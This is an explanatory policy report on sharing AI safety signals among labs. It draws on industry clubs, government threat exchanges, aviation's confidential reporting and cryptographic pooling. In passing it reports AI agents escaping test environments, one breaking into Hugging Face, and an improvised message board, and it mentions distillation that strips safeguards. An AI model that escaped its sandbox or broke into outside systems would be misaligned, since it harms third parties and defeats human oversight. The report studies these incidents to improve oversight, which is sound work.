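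Several important developers are also missing from the Forum. xAI signed the White House accord in September but is not a member. Neither are Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada or the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Hugging Face, the victim in July, is not a member either, so it had no channel under the agreement for asking the six labs whose agent had broken in. The Forum announced in February that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on the expansion. A user banned by all six members can still download one of the Chinese models and run it privately, where no company can monitor its use.

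### Sharing signals about model copying

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models through distillation. This is the clearest public example of rivals pooling warning signs.

Anthropic had described the problem in February, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. An analyst can see the pattern only by connecting the accounts, for instance through a shared payment method or nearly identical requests sent at the same times. Anthropic also said it was passing technical indicators to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities.

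Pooling helps because a copier can divide its accounts among several labs. Suppose each lab investigates any group of 500 or more accounts that share a payment processor and a style of request. A copier with 1,200 accounts could avoid investigation by opening 400 at each of three labs. If the labs compare payment details and request patterns, they can see all 1,200. They can do this without sharing the contents of the requests, which are most of what customers would want to keep private.

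Meserole told Congress that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a security problem as well as a commercial one. The new model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if it is released openly, anyone can use those abilities for an attack. He asked the government for clearer guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. If the labs' lawyers are uncertain about sharing information on distillation, they will probably be more cautious about warning signs with a weaker commercial justification.

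The copying case shows that the labs can set up an exchange when they want one. It is weaker evidence that they would share other things, because every member is a victim of the copying, the reports embarrass nobody, and each lab stands to lose revenue if it continues. None of this is true of a near miss. The exchange also did not end the copying, since US labs were still warning the authorities about sophisticated distillation in September. Outsiders cannot tell how much worse the copying would have been without the exchange.

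### Lantern and the pooling of abusive accounts

Consumer platforms have more experience pooling signals about individual users. In November 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual abuse, launched the Lantern programme with companies including Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox, Snap and Twitch. An abuser may approach a child in a game, then move the conversation to a private messaging service, so neither company sees the whole pattern. The labs have much the same difficulty with banned users who move to a competitor.

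A company that finds someone breaking its child safety rules can upload a signal to Lantern, such as an email address, a username or a hash (a digital fingerprint that identifies copies of a known image). Other members search their own platforms for a match. They are supposed to treat a match as a reason to investigate, and each decides for itself whether the person has broken its rules. Meta, a member, supplied the technical infrastructure.

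In a trial before the launch, the file storage company Mega shared web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Facebook pages and Instagram accounts. According to the Tech Coalition's annual reports, the total number of signals was about 768,000 by the end of 2023 and just over a million a year later. The programme helped members take action against roughly 31,000 accounts in 2023 and 102,000 in 2024. If companies can publish totals on a subject as sensitive as child abuse, the Frontier Model Forum could probably do the same for jailbreaks without revealing anything dangerous.

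The privacy objections to Lantern centre on the fact that a count of closed accounts does not show how many belonged to innocent people. Someone whose details enter a shared database may never find out. If the original company made a mistake, several others may repeat it, and the user will have to appeal to each of them without knowing where the accusation began. In 2022, before Lantern existed, *The New York Times* reported a mistake of this kind. A father had photographed his toddler's groin at a nurse's request so that a doctor could diagnose an infection. Google's software flagged the pictures and the company closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore it. Civil liberties advocates also worry that companies will search private messages for the state without the warrants that the police would need.

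AI labs would probably make more mistakes of this kind. A hash can identify a known illegal image very reliably, but a question about stabilising a toxin could come from a student, a novelist or someone who tests vaccines. People also tell chatbots about their health, their work and their marriages, so a lab that investigates a match may read much that has nothing to do with weapons. A lab could reduce the harm by sharing how a banned group operates but not names or addresses, though a rival would then find it harder to recognise a particular person who opens a new account.

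### Twelve million indicators and too little context

The largest American experiment in pooling information about cyber threats shows that the number of signals shared can mean little. In 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which companies and government bodies exchange indicators directly between machines. An indicator is a technical clue to an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. The government runs the service, but it depends on voluntary contributions, as a body run by companies would.

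The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has reviewed the service repeatedly. The figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The middle column also includes defensive measures, which are techniques for blocking an attack.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
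|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.04 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.89 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.81 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.05 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.28 million | 105 |

The number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because a federal agency that had been supplying about 9 million of them stopped. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes the agency's departure to unspecified security concerns about moving data into the service. CISA had paused recruiting participants in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation learned about the service only through its own research.

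The recovery in 2024 was fragile because it depended largely on one cybersecurity company. The company joined that March and added more than 4 million entries to the collection for federal agencies (83% of that collection) and more than 4 million to the public one (89%). Without it, the total for the year would have been below 2.3 million. If the company sent much the same material to both collections, the published figure counts many indicators twice.

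Quality was a problem even when the volume of shared indicators was at its highest. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022) covers 2019 and 2020, when the volume more than doubled. Federal agencies and companies told the investigators that most indicators came with too little context to act on. An indicator might consist of only an internet address and a date. A hospital that receives it cannot tell whether the address belongs to a hacker or to a hosting company that thousands of innocent websites use, so blocking it could do more harm than ignoring it. Sometimes the explanation existed but remained classified after CISA had released the indicator. The inspector general also blamed the service's limited functions and a shortage of staff.

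The loss of 93% of the indicators may therefore have done less damage than it seems. The participants the watchdog interviewed for its 2025 review found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 it approached gave any feedback, and organisations that value a service are more likely to respond.

Meserole's advice to Congress to "focus on signal rather than volume" fits this record. Six labs that exchange a few dozen well-explained findings a year could learn more than CISA's participants learned from millions of addresses. But a small group is even more exposed to the departure of one large contributor. If the lab with the strongest models stopped sharing, which a voluntary agreement could not prevent, the others would lose the best early evidence of what their own models might soon be able to do.

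### Money and legal cover

Clubs that rely on government support can also lose it. The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments, and federal money had long let thousands of them join for free. In March 2025, CISA cut about $10 million from the funding of the Multi-State ISAC and a sister centre for election offices. It then let the Multi-State ISAC's funding agreement end on September 30. The Multi-State ISAC began charging for membership, which small towns and school districts are the least able to pay for, though they tend to have the weakest defences. The Frontier Model Forum avoids this problem because some of the richest companies in the world fund it, but it depends on the goodwill of the firms whose conduct it may need to question.

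The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats, expired on October 1, 2025, the day after the Multi-State ISAC lost its federal funding. Hersman cites the Act as a precedent for her fusion centre. It covers sharing between companies as well as with the government, protects participants from antitrust claims and other legal liability, and exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure laws. In return, participants must remove personal information from what they share. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), recent reviews by inspectors general have found no personal information shared in breach of the Act.

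Congress restored the Act on November 12, 2025, but only until January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days before a spending bill on February 3 extended it to September 30, 2026. In *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the firm warned that the short renewals and lapses made it hard for companies to plan. A third extension keeps the Act in force until December 11, 2026, when its protections will lapse again unless Congress acts.

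Most of the people involved want a longer renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked for one until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and will accept a long-term renewal only with an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The House has attached a renewal until 2035 to its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version of that bill failed a procedural vote in July (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

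The effect of the lapses is less clear. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing body for security companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing from starting. A lab considering whether to send its first near-miss report lacks the contracts and habits that established ISACs can fall back on. In November, according to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, relayed experts' concern that uncertainty about liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

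Even a permanent Act would protect only some of what the labs might exchange. The Act does not specifically address AI, and although Daniel believes its definitions could cover much of what AI requires, he would like Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks". A jailbreak that lets hackers misuse a model might qualify as a security vulnerability under the existing text. A test result indicating that a model can help design a pathogen probably would not, because it describes neither an attack on a computer nor a weakness in one. For that kind of warning sign, the labs have to rely on their private agreement and their lawyers' reading of competition law.

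### An AI-ISAC and a standards authority

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI. It would be the first to serve a technology instead of an economic sector, Cybersecurity Dive reported. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats and brief officials, who could then alert hospitals, banks and other operators. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was going around the government and he knew of no launch date. He also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

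The White House has since focused on other bodies, including the group on software flaws that it launched in July and the Super Intelligence Force. CISA, which has the longest experience of running exchanges with industry, is not part of the Force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said this could hamper the Force's work with operators of critical infrastructure. On November 12 the Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). These reports would come from victims of attacks, so they would complement what labs know about their own models but could not replace it.

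Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, want to go further than voluntary sharing by launching a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on an article in *The Information* and later coverage. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems. The head of Cohere has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

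A common reporting standard could help an analyst spot pooled incidents that share a cause. Every lab would record the same facts about a near miss, such as what the agent was trying to do, which safeguard failed and whether an outside contractor had set up the test. The companies in the July break-ins had to work out the shared cause from one another's public statements.

The Authority's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and because the law requires most brokerage firms to belong, expulsion can put a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The labs' version would have no government oversight, and its founders have not set out its enforcement powers. They originally wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order did not win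 enough support within the administration.

The Authority may find it hard to make a reluctant lab report anything without such powers. But if it had them, it would lose the main attraction of a club, because members would be talking to a body that can punish them. The companies could leave candid exchanges to the Forum and give the Authority only the incidents that its rules require. A lab would then have to decide which of the two to tell about an ambiguous near miss, and its lawyers would usually prefer the Forum because it cannot impose a penalty.

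## Confidential reports to a neutral body, on the aviation model

Under a scheme set up in response to a crash, American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before passing the reports on. People who want a similar body for AI argue that staff will be candid about near misses only if they have these protections.

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington when strong winds led the crew to divert to Dulles Airport, west of the city. A controller cleared them to approach runway 12 while they were still 44 nautical miles out, and gave them no minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The controller expected him to follow the minimum altitudes on his chart. The aircraft hit a mountain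 at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. The NTSB's crash report, *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), doesn't name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies it as United. In January 1974 United had begun letting its pilots report errors anonymously and had promised not to discipline them, which is probably why it heard about this one. Its staff contacted the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would start giving the clearance about 30 nautical miles out. They also showed the chart to several other United pilots, who all read it correctly. United saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, and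 it warned only its own crews.

The FAA already had part of the warning, so this was not simply a failure to share, as the story is often told. TWA and the US Air Force had told the agency that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach", and the NTSB listed the agency's failure over several years to resolve the confusion as a contributing factor. A report of a near-crash might have been harder to dismiss than a complaint about wording. A bulletin might also have prompted TWA's captain to ask the controller what the clearance meant. Another crew did ask, about half an hour before the crash, and landed without trouble. Witnesses told investigators that people didn't report such hazards to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment.

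### Why the regulator needed a go-between

The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them and offered a limited waiver of discipline, but pilots and others in aviation were wary. William Reynard, who later directed NASA's system, attributes their wariness to the FAA's role as the enforcer (Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). A pilot had to confess to the agency that could suspend her licence. Even if officials kept their promise, they would have read her account and might judge her next flight differently.

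The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA had no authority over pilots, and its researchers wanted the reports because they studied human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, it received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, and the staff used them to produce 130 alert bulletins. That was a promising start, but we don't know how many reports the FAA would have received if it had run the system itself.

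Reynard distinguishes two protections that people often confuse. "Use immunity" means that the FAA will not use the report as evidence. "Transactional immunity" spares the reporter a penalty even if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. He thinks a scheme could succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity. Reports kept arriving after the FAA narrowed the waiver of penalties in 1979, which fits his view. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, puts more weight on the waiver. It describes a "significant bureaucratic battle" within the government to make the immunity strong enough to get people talking. It also credits the legislation with naming NASA as the recipient, rather than "some third party" that officials could later replace.

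However, a regulator with the power to punish can also get candid reports if people believe its promise not to use that power. Under another programme, airline employees report their own violations to their employer and the FAA, which agree not to take legal or disciplinary action. The analysts who pool airline safety data had more than 136,000 of these reports by January 2013. Reporting through NASA makes the promise easier to believe, particularly at the start, when nobody has seen the regulator keep it.

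### One report, from submission to alert

Suppose a captain misreads a sign while taxiing and crosses a runway without permission, but nobody is hurt. That evening she reports it on NASA's form, which has a strip at the top for her name and contact details.

A pilot has ten days to report a violation, counted from when it happened or from when she knew or should have known about it. If a controller also saw the mistake, the FAA can still investigate and formally find that she broke the rules. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the error was inadvertent, the FAA has found no other violation by her in the previous five years, and she can prove that she reported on time. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show a pilot is unqualified or incompetent. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out these current terms.

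At NASA, two analysts screen the report within five working days. The staff are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA with the captain's name still on it, and also to the Justice Department for a crime or the NTSB for an accident. Hers describes neither, so the analysts look for other reports of the same event. If her co-pilot also reported it, they combine the two reports into one record so that nobody counts the event twice.

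An analyst may then telephone her, a step NASA calls a callback, because the form may explain what happened but not why. Perhaps the sign was in shadow, or the captain remembered a different route from a flight to the same airport the week before. After the call, NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as proof that she filed the report, keeping no copy. The staff also remove the names of people and companies and destroy the original report, so a lawyer who demands her name a year later should find no record of it. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality since NASA took charge.

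If the sign could mislead other crews, NASA alerts whoever can fix it without identifying the reporter. It sends an Alert Bulletin for urgent problems and a For Your Information notice for the rest. NASA cannot order a repair, but recipients sometimes act. In 2023, after a notice about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge the painted X on a closed stretch of pavement and move it nearer the runway edge. An FAA office answered another notice by promising to correct a chart.

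The system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Since 1976, it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one alert for every 246 reports, compared with one for every 11 in its first three months. Most reports now lead to no alert, but they can still be useful. Reynard writes that his staff could not say what a trivial report was, because one that looked unimportant alone sometimes helped reveal a serious problem when they read it with others.

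### How rival airlines pool their flight data

ASRS depends on people who notice something and decide to report it. Since 2007, American airlines have also pooled the recordings that aircraft make automatically, through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The airlines send these recordings to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. MITRE combines them with employees' safety reports, radar tracks and weather records.

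Competitors accept this because the system limits who can see their data and how it can be used. Each airline owns the data it supplies, and ASIAS guarantees that no other member can look at it directly. Airlines remove the names of the crew and the company before sending any data, according to a DOT Office of Inspector General audit, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). A board with members from the FAA, NASA, the airlines, the manufacturers and the unions approves every analysis. The FAA, which funds much of this work, does not let its inspectors use the confidential data to police airlines.

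Since 2010 an airline has also been able to compare itself with an anonymous average. Suppose 18 of every 10,000 of its landings follow an approach that was too fast or too high, while the average across the members is 12. The airline learns that its rate is 50% above average, and its staff can look for the reason in its training or schedules. It does not learn which rivals did better. If nearly every airline has a high rate at one runway, the problem probably lies in the route that controllers give them, and no airline could have established that from its own flights alone.

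Crews over Northern California were reporting more false or unnecessary warnings that they were about to hit the ground. In an early study, ASIAS analysts examined the pattern there and used what they learned to find other places across the country with frequent warnings. These false alarms are dangerous because pilots may learn to ignore the real ones.

Trust took time to develop. Members agreed to link their data flight by flight only in 2015, eight years after the programme began. Linked data later allowed a study of faults in the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway, and the FAA issued a safety alert about the faults in 2021. The programme started with a few airlines, and MITRE now counts 46, which account for more than 99% of US airline operations. But wide membership can hide gaps in the data. In 2013, when members' safety reports covered 95% of airline operations, the DOT Office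 of Inspector General found that their flight recordings covered only about 41%.

Keeping the regulator's inspectors out of the shared data limits their oversight. In the auditors' survey, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS said that access to national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. The FAA had planned to give its staff more of this information in 2010 but kept postponing it, and inspectors still had no access to the national trends in early 2021. They now get some of the benefit indirectly. According to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, they check that airlines have considered the risks ASIAS identified, and can increase their surveillance of an airline that has not. This lets the FAA act on those risks without seeing who contributed what data.

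### How much of the 83% belongs to pooling

Advocates of data sharing often cite the 83% fall in the risk of dying on an American commercial flight between 1998 and 2008. The FAA attributes this to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership between government and industry that began work in the late 1990s, after two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people. The road safety regulator, NHTSA (2016), credits CAST along with new aircraft, regulations and "other activities".

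ASIAS can have contributed almost nothing to the 83% reduction in risk. By the programme's own timeline, CAST announced the reduction in the autumn of 2007, just as ASIAS was starting. CAST had relied mainly on studies of past accidents, which official investigators had already published. NASA's reporting system ran throughout the decade, but it had already been running for more than twenty years, so its existence does not explain why the risk fell when it did. The system may well have given CAST some of its ideas.

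The evidence for pooling is better after 2007, but smaller in scale. ASIAS reports more than 150 studies, which led CAST to adopt 24 voluntary safety measures and the FAA to publish three safety alerts. In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on pooled data, with no accident to prompt them. In 2022, after a decade of work, the FAA introduced an offset approach to a runway at Denver to reduce the risk of collisions between aircraft landing side by side. Nobody can count the crashes these changes prevented. The system also missed things. The NTSB cited a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the failures behind the midair collision near Washington in January 2025.

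### What voluntary reports cannot measure

A count of voluntary reports depends on how many mistakes people make and how willing they are to report them. An airline whose crews make 100 errors and report 60% of them will produce 60 reports. A rival whose crews make 300 errors and report only 10% will produce 30, so it will look twice as safe even though its crews make three times as many errors. The count also depends on the number of flights. NASA received about 108,000 reports in 2019 and 66,000 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* points out that NASA's database is not a statistically valid sample, though people often treat it as one.

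NASA tried to fill this gap with a telephone survey of pilots. *The National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service (NAOMS)* (Connors, Mauro and Statler, 2012) describes in detail how the survey of that name was developed. The researchers chose pilots at random and asked how often they had seen particular hazards, which allowed them to estimate rates. They conducted more than 20,000 interviews in the early 2000s. In 2007 NASA refused a request from the Associated Press for the results, saying that publication could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. The AP reported that the survey had found near collisions and some other hazards to be at least twice as common as official monitoring suggested. NASA's administrator disowned the refusal before Congress, though he also questioned the survey's methods, and the agency released an edited version of the results on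 December 31.

NASA had protected pilots' confidentiality for three decades, yet it withheld safety results to protect the industry. A neutral body for AI would be tempted to do the same if its totals made the labs that supplied the data look bad. Its founders could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which totals it must publish and when.

### AI schemes built on the aviation model

Researchers have suggested borrowing from aviation for years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) urged developers to share incidents routinely, through channels such as common databases. *Certified Safe* (2024) lists several later proposals, including a 2023 article by Kris Shrishak that advised people dealing with an AI near miss to "look to the skies". *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers who share information about risks with one another can better plan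 for emergencies and screen customers, and that regular reporting could bring the industry's safety culture closer to aviation's.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes a system for developers and users to report harmful events that occur after a model's release, and cites ASRS as an example of how confidentiality encourages reporting. But this system would have missed several of the most alarming events of 2026, which happened during tests, some of them on unreleased models.

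In October 2024 MITRE launched its own AI scheme, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, which accepts reports of attacks on AI systems and of accidents involving them, removes identifying details and circulates the results among its members. Anyone can submit a report through a website. The organisations that helped MITRE develop the initiative were largely companies that use AI or sell security, such as JPMorgan Chase and CrowdStrike, along with Microsoft. It is therefore more likely to receive a report that someone has tricked a bank's chatbot than one that a lab's unreleased model has left its test environment. In practice it is closer to an industry sharing centre than to NASA's system, which was built around individuals admitting their own mistakes.

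Few governments have anything comparable. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Where AI differs from flying

The break-ins of 2026 that shared a cause are the best argument for an AI version of ASRS. If an engineer had noticed in April that a badly configured test let a model reach the open internet, a neutral analyst could have called her, found out which setting was wrong and warned the other labs without naming hers. That might have prevented several later incidents. But Anthropic's staff did not know about their April case until they searched for it in July, so they could not have reported it through a confidential channel before then.

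For this reason ASIAS may be the better model. Labs already record what their models do in tests, much as airlines record flights. Each lab could run the same search over its own records and send a neutral body only the number of runs searched and the number of cases found. This would also bring in the clean results that voluntary reports leave out. Anthropic's first search found three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000.

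Comparing labs on such figures would require care because there are few labs and the events are rare. A second lab with the same underlying rate that searched 100,000 runs would expect about two cases but have a 12% chance of finding none, assuming the runs are independent. It could easily mistake that luck for being safer than Anthropic. By contrast, ASIAS had recordings from more than 9 million flights by 2013. A presentation by NASA (2021) on applying its reporting model to cybersecurity notes that analysts sometimes need large volumes of data to understand a weak signal. With so few labs, removing a lab's name also may not hide its identity.

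An AI engineer also has less to gain from reporting than a pilot does. Reporting helps a pilot protect her licence, because the agency that threatens it also offers the waiver. An AI engineer has no licence to protect and is more likely to fear her employer, which may regard her report as a leak. Her employer fears several authorities, including state attorneys general and the officials who administer export controls, and a promise from one does not bind the others. Only Congress could offer labs protection as broad as pilots get from the FAA, and it would have to override state law to do so.

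The exclusions would need rewriting too. NASA must hand over reports of crimes with the names attached, and breaking into a company's computers is ordinarily a crime. Prosecutors would normally have to show that a person intended the break-in, which is doubtful when an AI agent acts on its own during a test. If the aviation rules had been copied unchanged, OpenAI's staff could probably have reported the improvised message board in May with full confidentiality, but a report of the July breach might have gone directly to the Justice Department. The waiver also covers only inadvertent violations, and the staff on call in June deliberately let the test continue. Their decision may have been an honest one, and it is the kind that other labs would most want to learn from.

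Trade secrets are harder to remove from an AI lab's report than identifying details are from a pilot's. NASA can delete the airline, flight number and crew from a report about a misleading sign without losing the lesson. A lab's report might explain that its model escaped by finding an unknown flaw in the machine running its test environment. The other labs, which are its rivals, need that detail to learn from the escape, but it would also show them how capable the model is and show attackers where to look. If an editor cuts it, the other labs get little more than advice to be careful.

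Aviation also has a shared record of accidents, from which investigators have learned which near misses to worry about. They know from examining wreckage that descending too early kills people. Nobody has comparable evidence about which odd behaviours in AI systems tend to come before a disaster, so a neutral analyst would have to rely more on judgement when deciding what deserves an alert. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis that would help build such a record. He wants the European Union to separate AI incident reporting from legal liability, as aviation does, and to set up independent authorities to investigate incidents.

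The choice of host would matter as much as it did in 1975. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests the labs' models and has staff who could understand the reports. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers most export controls, so a lab would be confiding in an agency that shares a department with the officials it fears. MITRE has no power to punish anyone and has kept competing airlines' data separate for nearly two decades. It depends heavily on government contracts, but the regulator also funds NASA's system, and pilots still send that system thousands of reports a month.

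## Cryptography that combines signals no one else can read

In 2013 Boston's city government wanted to measure the pay gap between men and women at local companies. The companies supported the idea but feared legal and commercial trouble if their payroll figures got out. The organisations that might have collected the figures feared lawsuits too. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project stalled until Boston University offered a way to compute the totals without revealing any company's figures. Plans for a neutral body to collect warning signs from AI labs could stall for the same reason. The labs would have to agree on an organisation they all trust, and it would have to be willing to hold records that could be subpoenaed or stolen.

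Secure multi-party computation replaces that organisation with a procedure. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) gives the two requirements: the parties' inputs stay hidden during the computation, and the answer is correct. Neither requirement prevents a party from entering false figures or limits what people can infer from a correct answer. The procedure also depends on what the labs want, which may be a total, a match between two lists, or a way to release a report only after someone else has made the same one.

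### Secret sharing, for totals

Suppose three labs want to know how many times their models have escaped from a test environment this year. Lab A has counted 4 cases, Lab B none and Lab C 7. They choose three organisations to hold pieces of these counts: a university, an audit firm and a government testing office. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. For example, 105 becomes 4.

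Lab A, whose count is 4, picks two random numbers from 0 to 100, say 37 and 52. It then chooses a third, 16, so that the three add up to 105, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 101. It sends one number to each organisation, and the other labs do the same with their own counts.

| | University | Audit firm | Testing office | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 37 | 52 | 16 | 4 |
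| Lab B | 80 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Lab C | 25 | 90 | 94 | 7 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 41 | 52 | 19 | 11 |

Each organisation adds up its own column and publishes only the sum. The published numbers are 41, 52 and 19, which add up to 112, or 11 modulo 101. That is the right total. (The audit firm's sum equals the piece it received from Lab A only by chance, because its other two pieces add up to 101.)

The university learns nothing about Lab A's count from the 37, because Lab A drew that number at random and would have been just as likely to send it if its count had been 0 or 90. Suppose the audit firm breaks the rules and shows the university its 52. Their pieces add up to 89, but the count still depends on the missing piece. If that piece is 12, the count is 0; if it is 16, the count is 4; and if it is 17, the count is 5. All 101 possibilities remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help,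 because the two pieces contain no information about the count. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security, and *SecureRouter* (2026) also relies on it.

The modulus has to be larger than any total the labs might reach. With a modulus of 101, for example, 105 escapes would look like 4. A Boston project ran into a similar limit in 2018, when nine companies were pooling figures on their dealings with minority-owned businesses. The software accepted entries only up to about 4.3 billion, and one company had a larger figure. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues describe in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* how they rebuilt all the shares with a larger modulus mid-session. They didn't read any entry, though they did learn that one company's figure was above the limit.

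Labs could use the same procedure to combine evidence. In the earlier example, three labs each saw something five times as likely if a threat was real, and they multiplied the factors to get 125. Adding the logarithms of the factors is equivalent to multiplying them, so each lab could enter the base-10 logarithm of its factor, 0.699, in thousandths, as 699. With a larger modulus, the total is 2,097, and 10 to the power of 2.097 is 125. A lab whose search found nothing would enter minus 699, for a factor of one fifth. Two alarms and one clean result then give 699, a factor of 5, and nobody learns which lab found nothing.

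However, if two labs received the same tip, the total counts it twice. An analyst at a neutral body might notice the duplicate, but this procedure hides the details that would reveal it. The labs would have to agree beforehand to leave out anything they learned from a shared source.

Adding is easy because each organisation can do it alone. To multiply two hidden numbers, x and y, the organisations have to communicate. They start with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, ab, which someone has prepared in advance. They then reveal x − a and y − b, which give nothing away because a and b are random, and use the identity

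xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + ab

Each term on the right is either a public number or a public number times a number the organisations already hold in shares, so they can work out their shares of xy without learning x or y. Cryptographers call the prepared numbers a Beaver triple. Finding the larger of two hidden numbers takes even more steps. In principle these operations are enough to compute anything a computer can, but complicated questions may take too long.

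### Farmers, employers and banks

The first large practical use of secure multiparty computation was an auction. Danish farmers held contracts to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only sugar beet processor. When the European Union cut its subsidies, the contracts needed to move to the farmers who could profit most from them. The farmers were reluctant to let Danisco see their bids, because a bid reveals a lot about a farm's finances and Danisco was still negotiating terms with them. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* reports that hiring an outside auctioneer would have been very expensive.

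Instead, Danisco, the growers' association and a research project each ran one server, and every farmer's computer split the bid into shares for the three. On January 14, 2008, the servers computed the price at which supply met demand for 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The servers needed only about 12 comparisons to search 4,000 possible prices, because each one compared total supply with total demand at the middle price and ruled out half the remaining prices. They could publish each result because anyone who knew the final price could work it out.

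No single party could read a bid, but any two could have done so together. The design also assumed that all three parties would be what cryptographers call semi-honest, meaning that they would follow the procedure even if they were curious about the data. This was reasonable because Danisco and the growers had opposite interests. Labs could choose the holders of the shares on the same principle, for instance a lab, a government testing office and a privacy organisation. Bogetoft and colleagues also point out that each party could choose not to know the bids, so nobody had to negotiate over who would be responsible for a leak.

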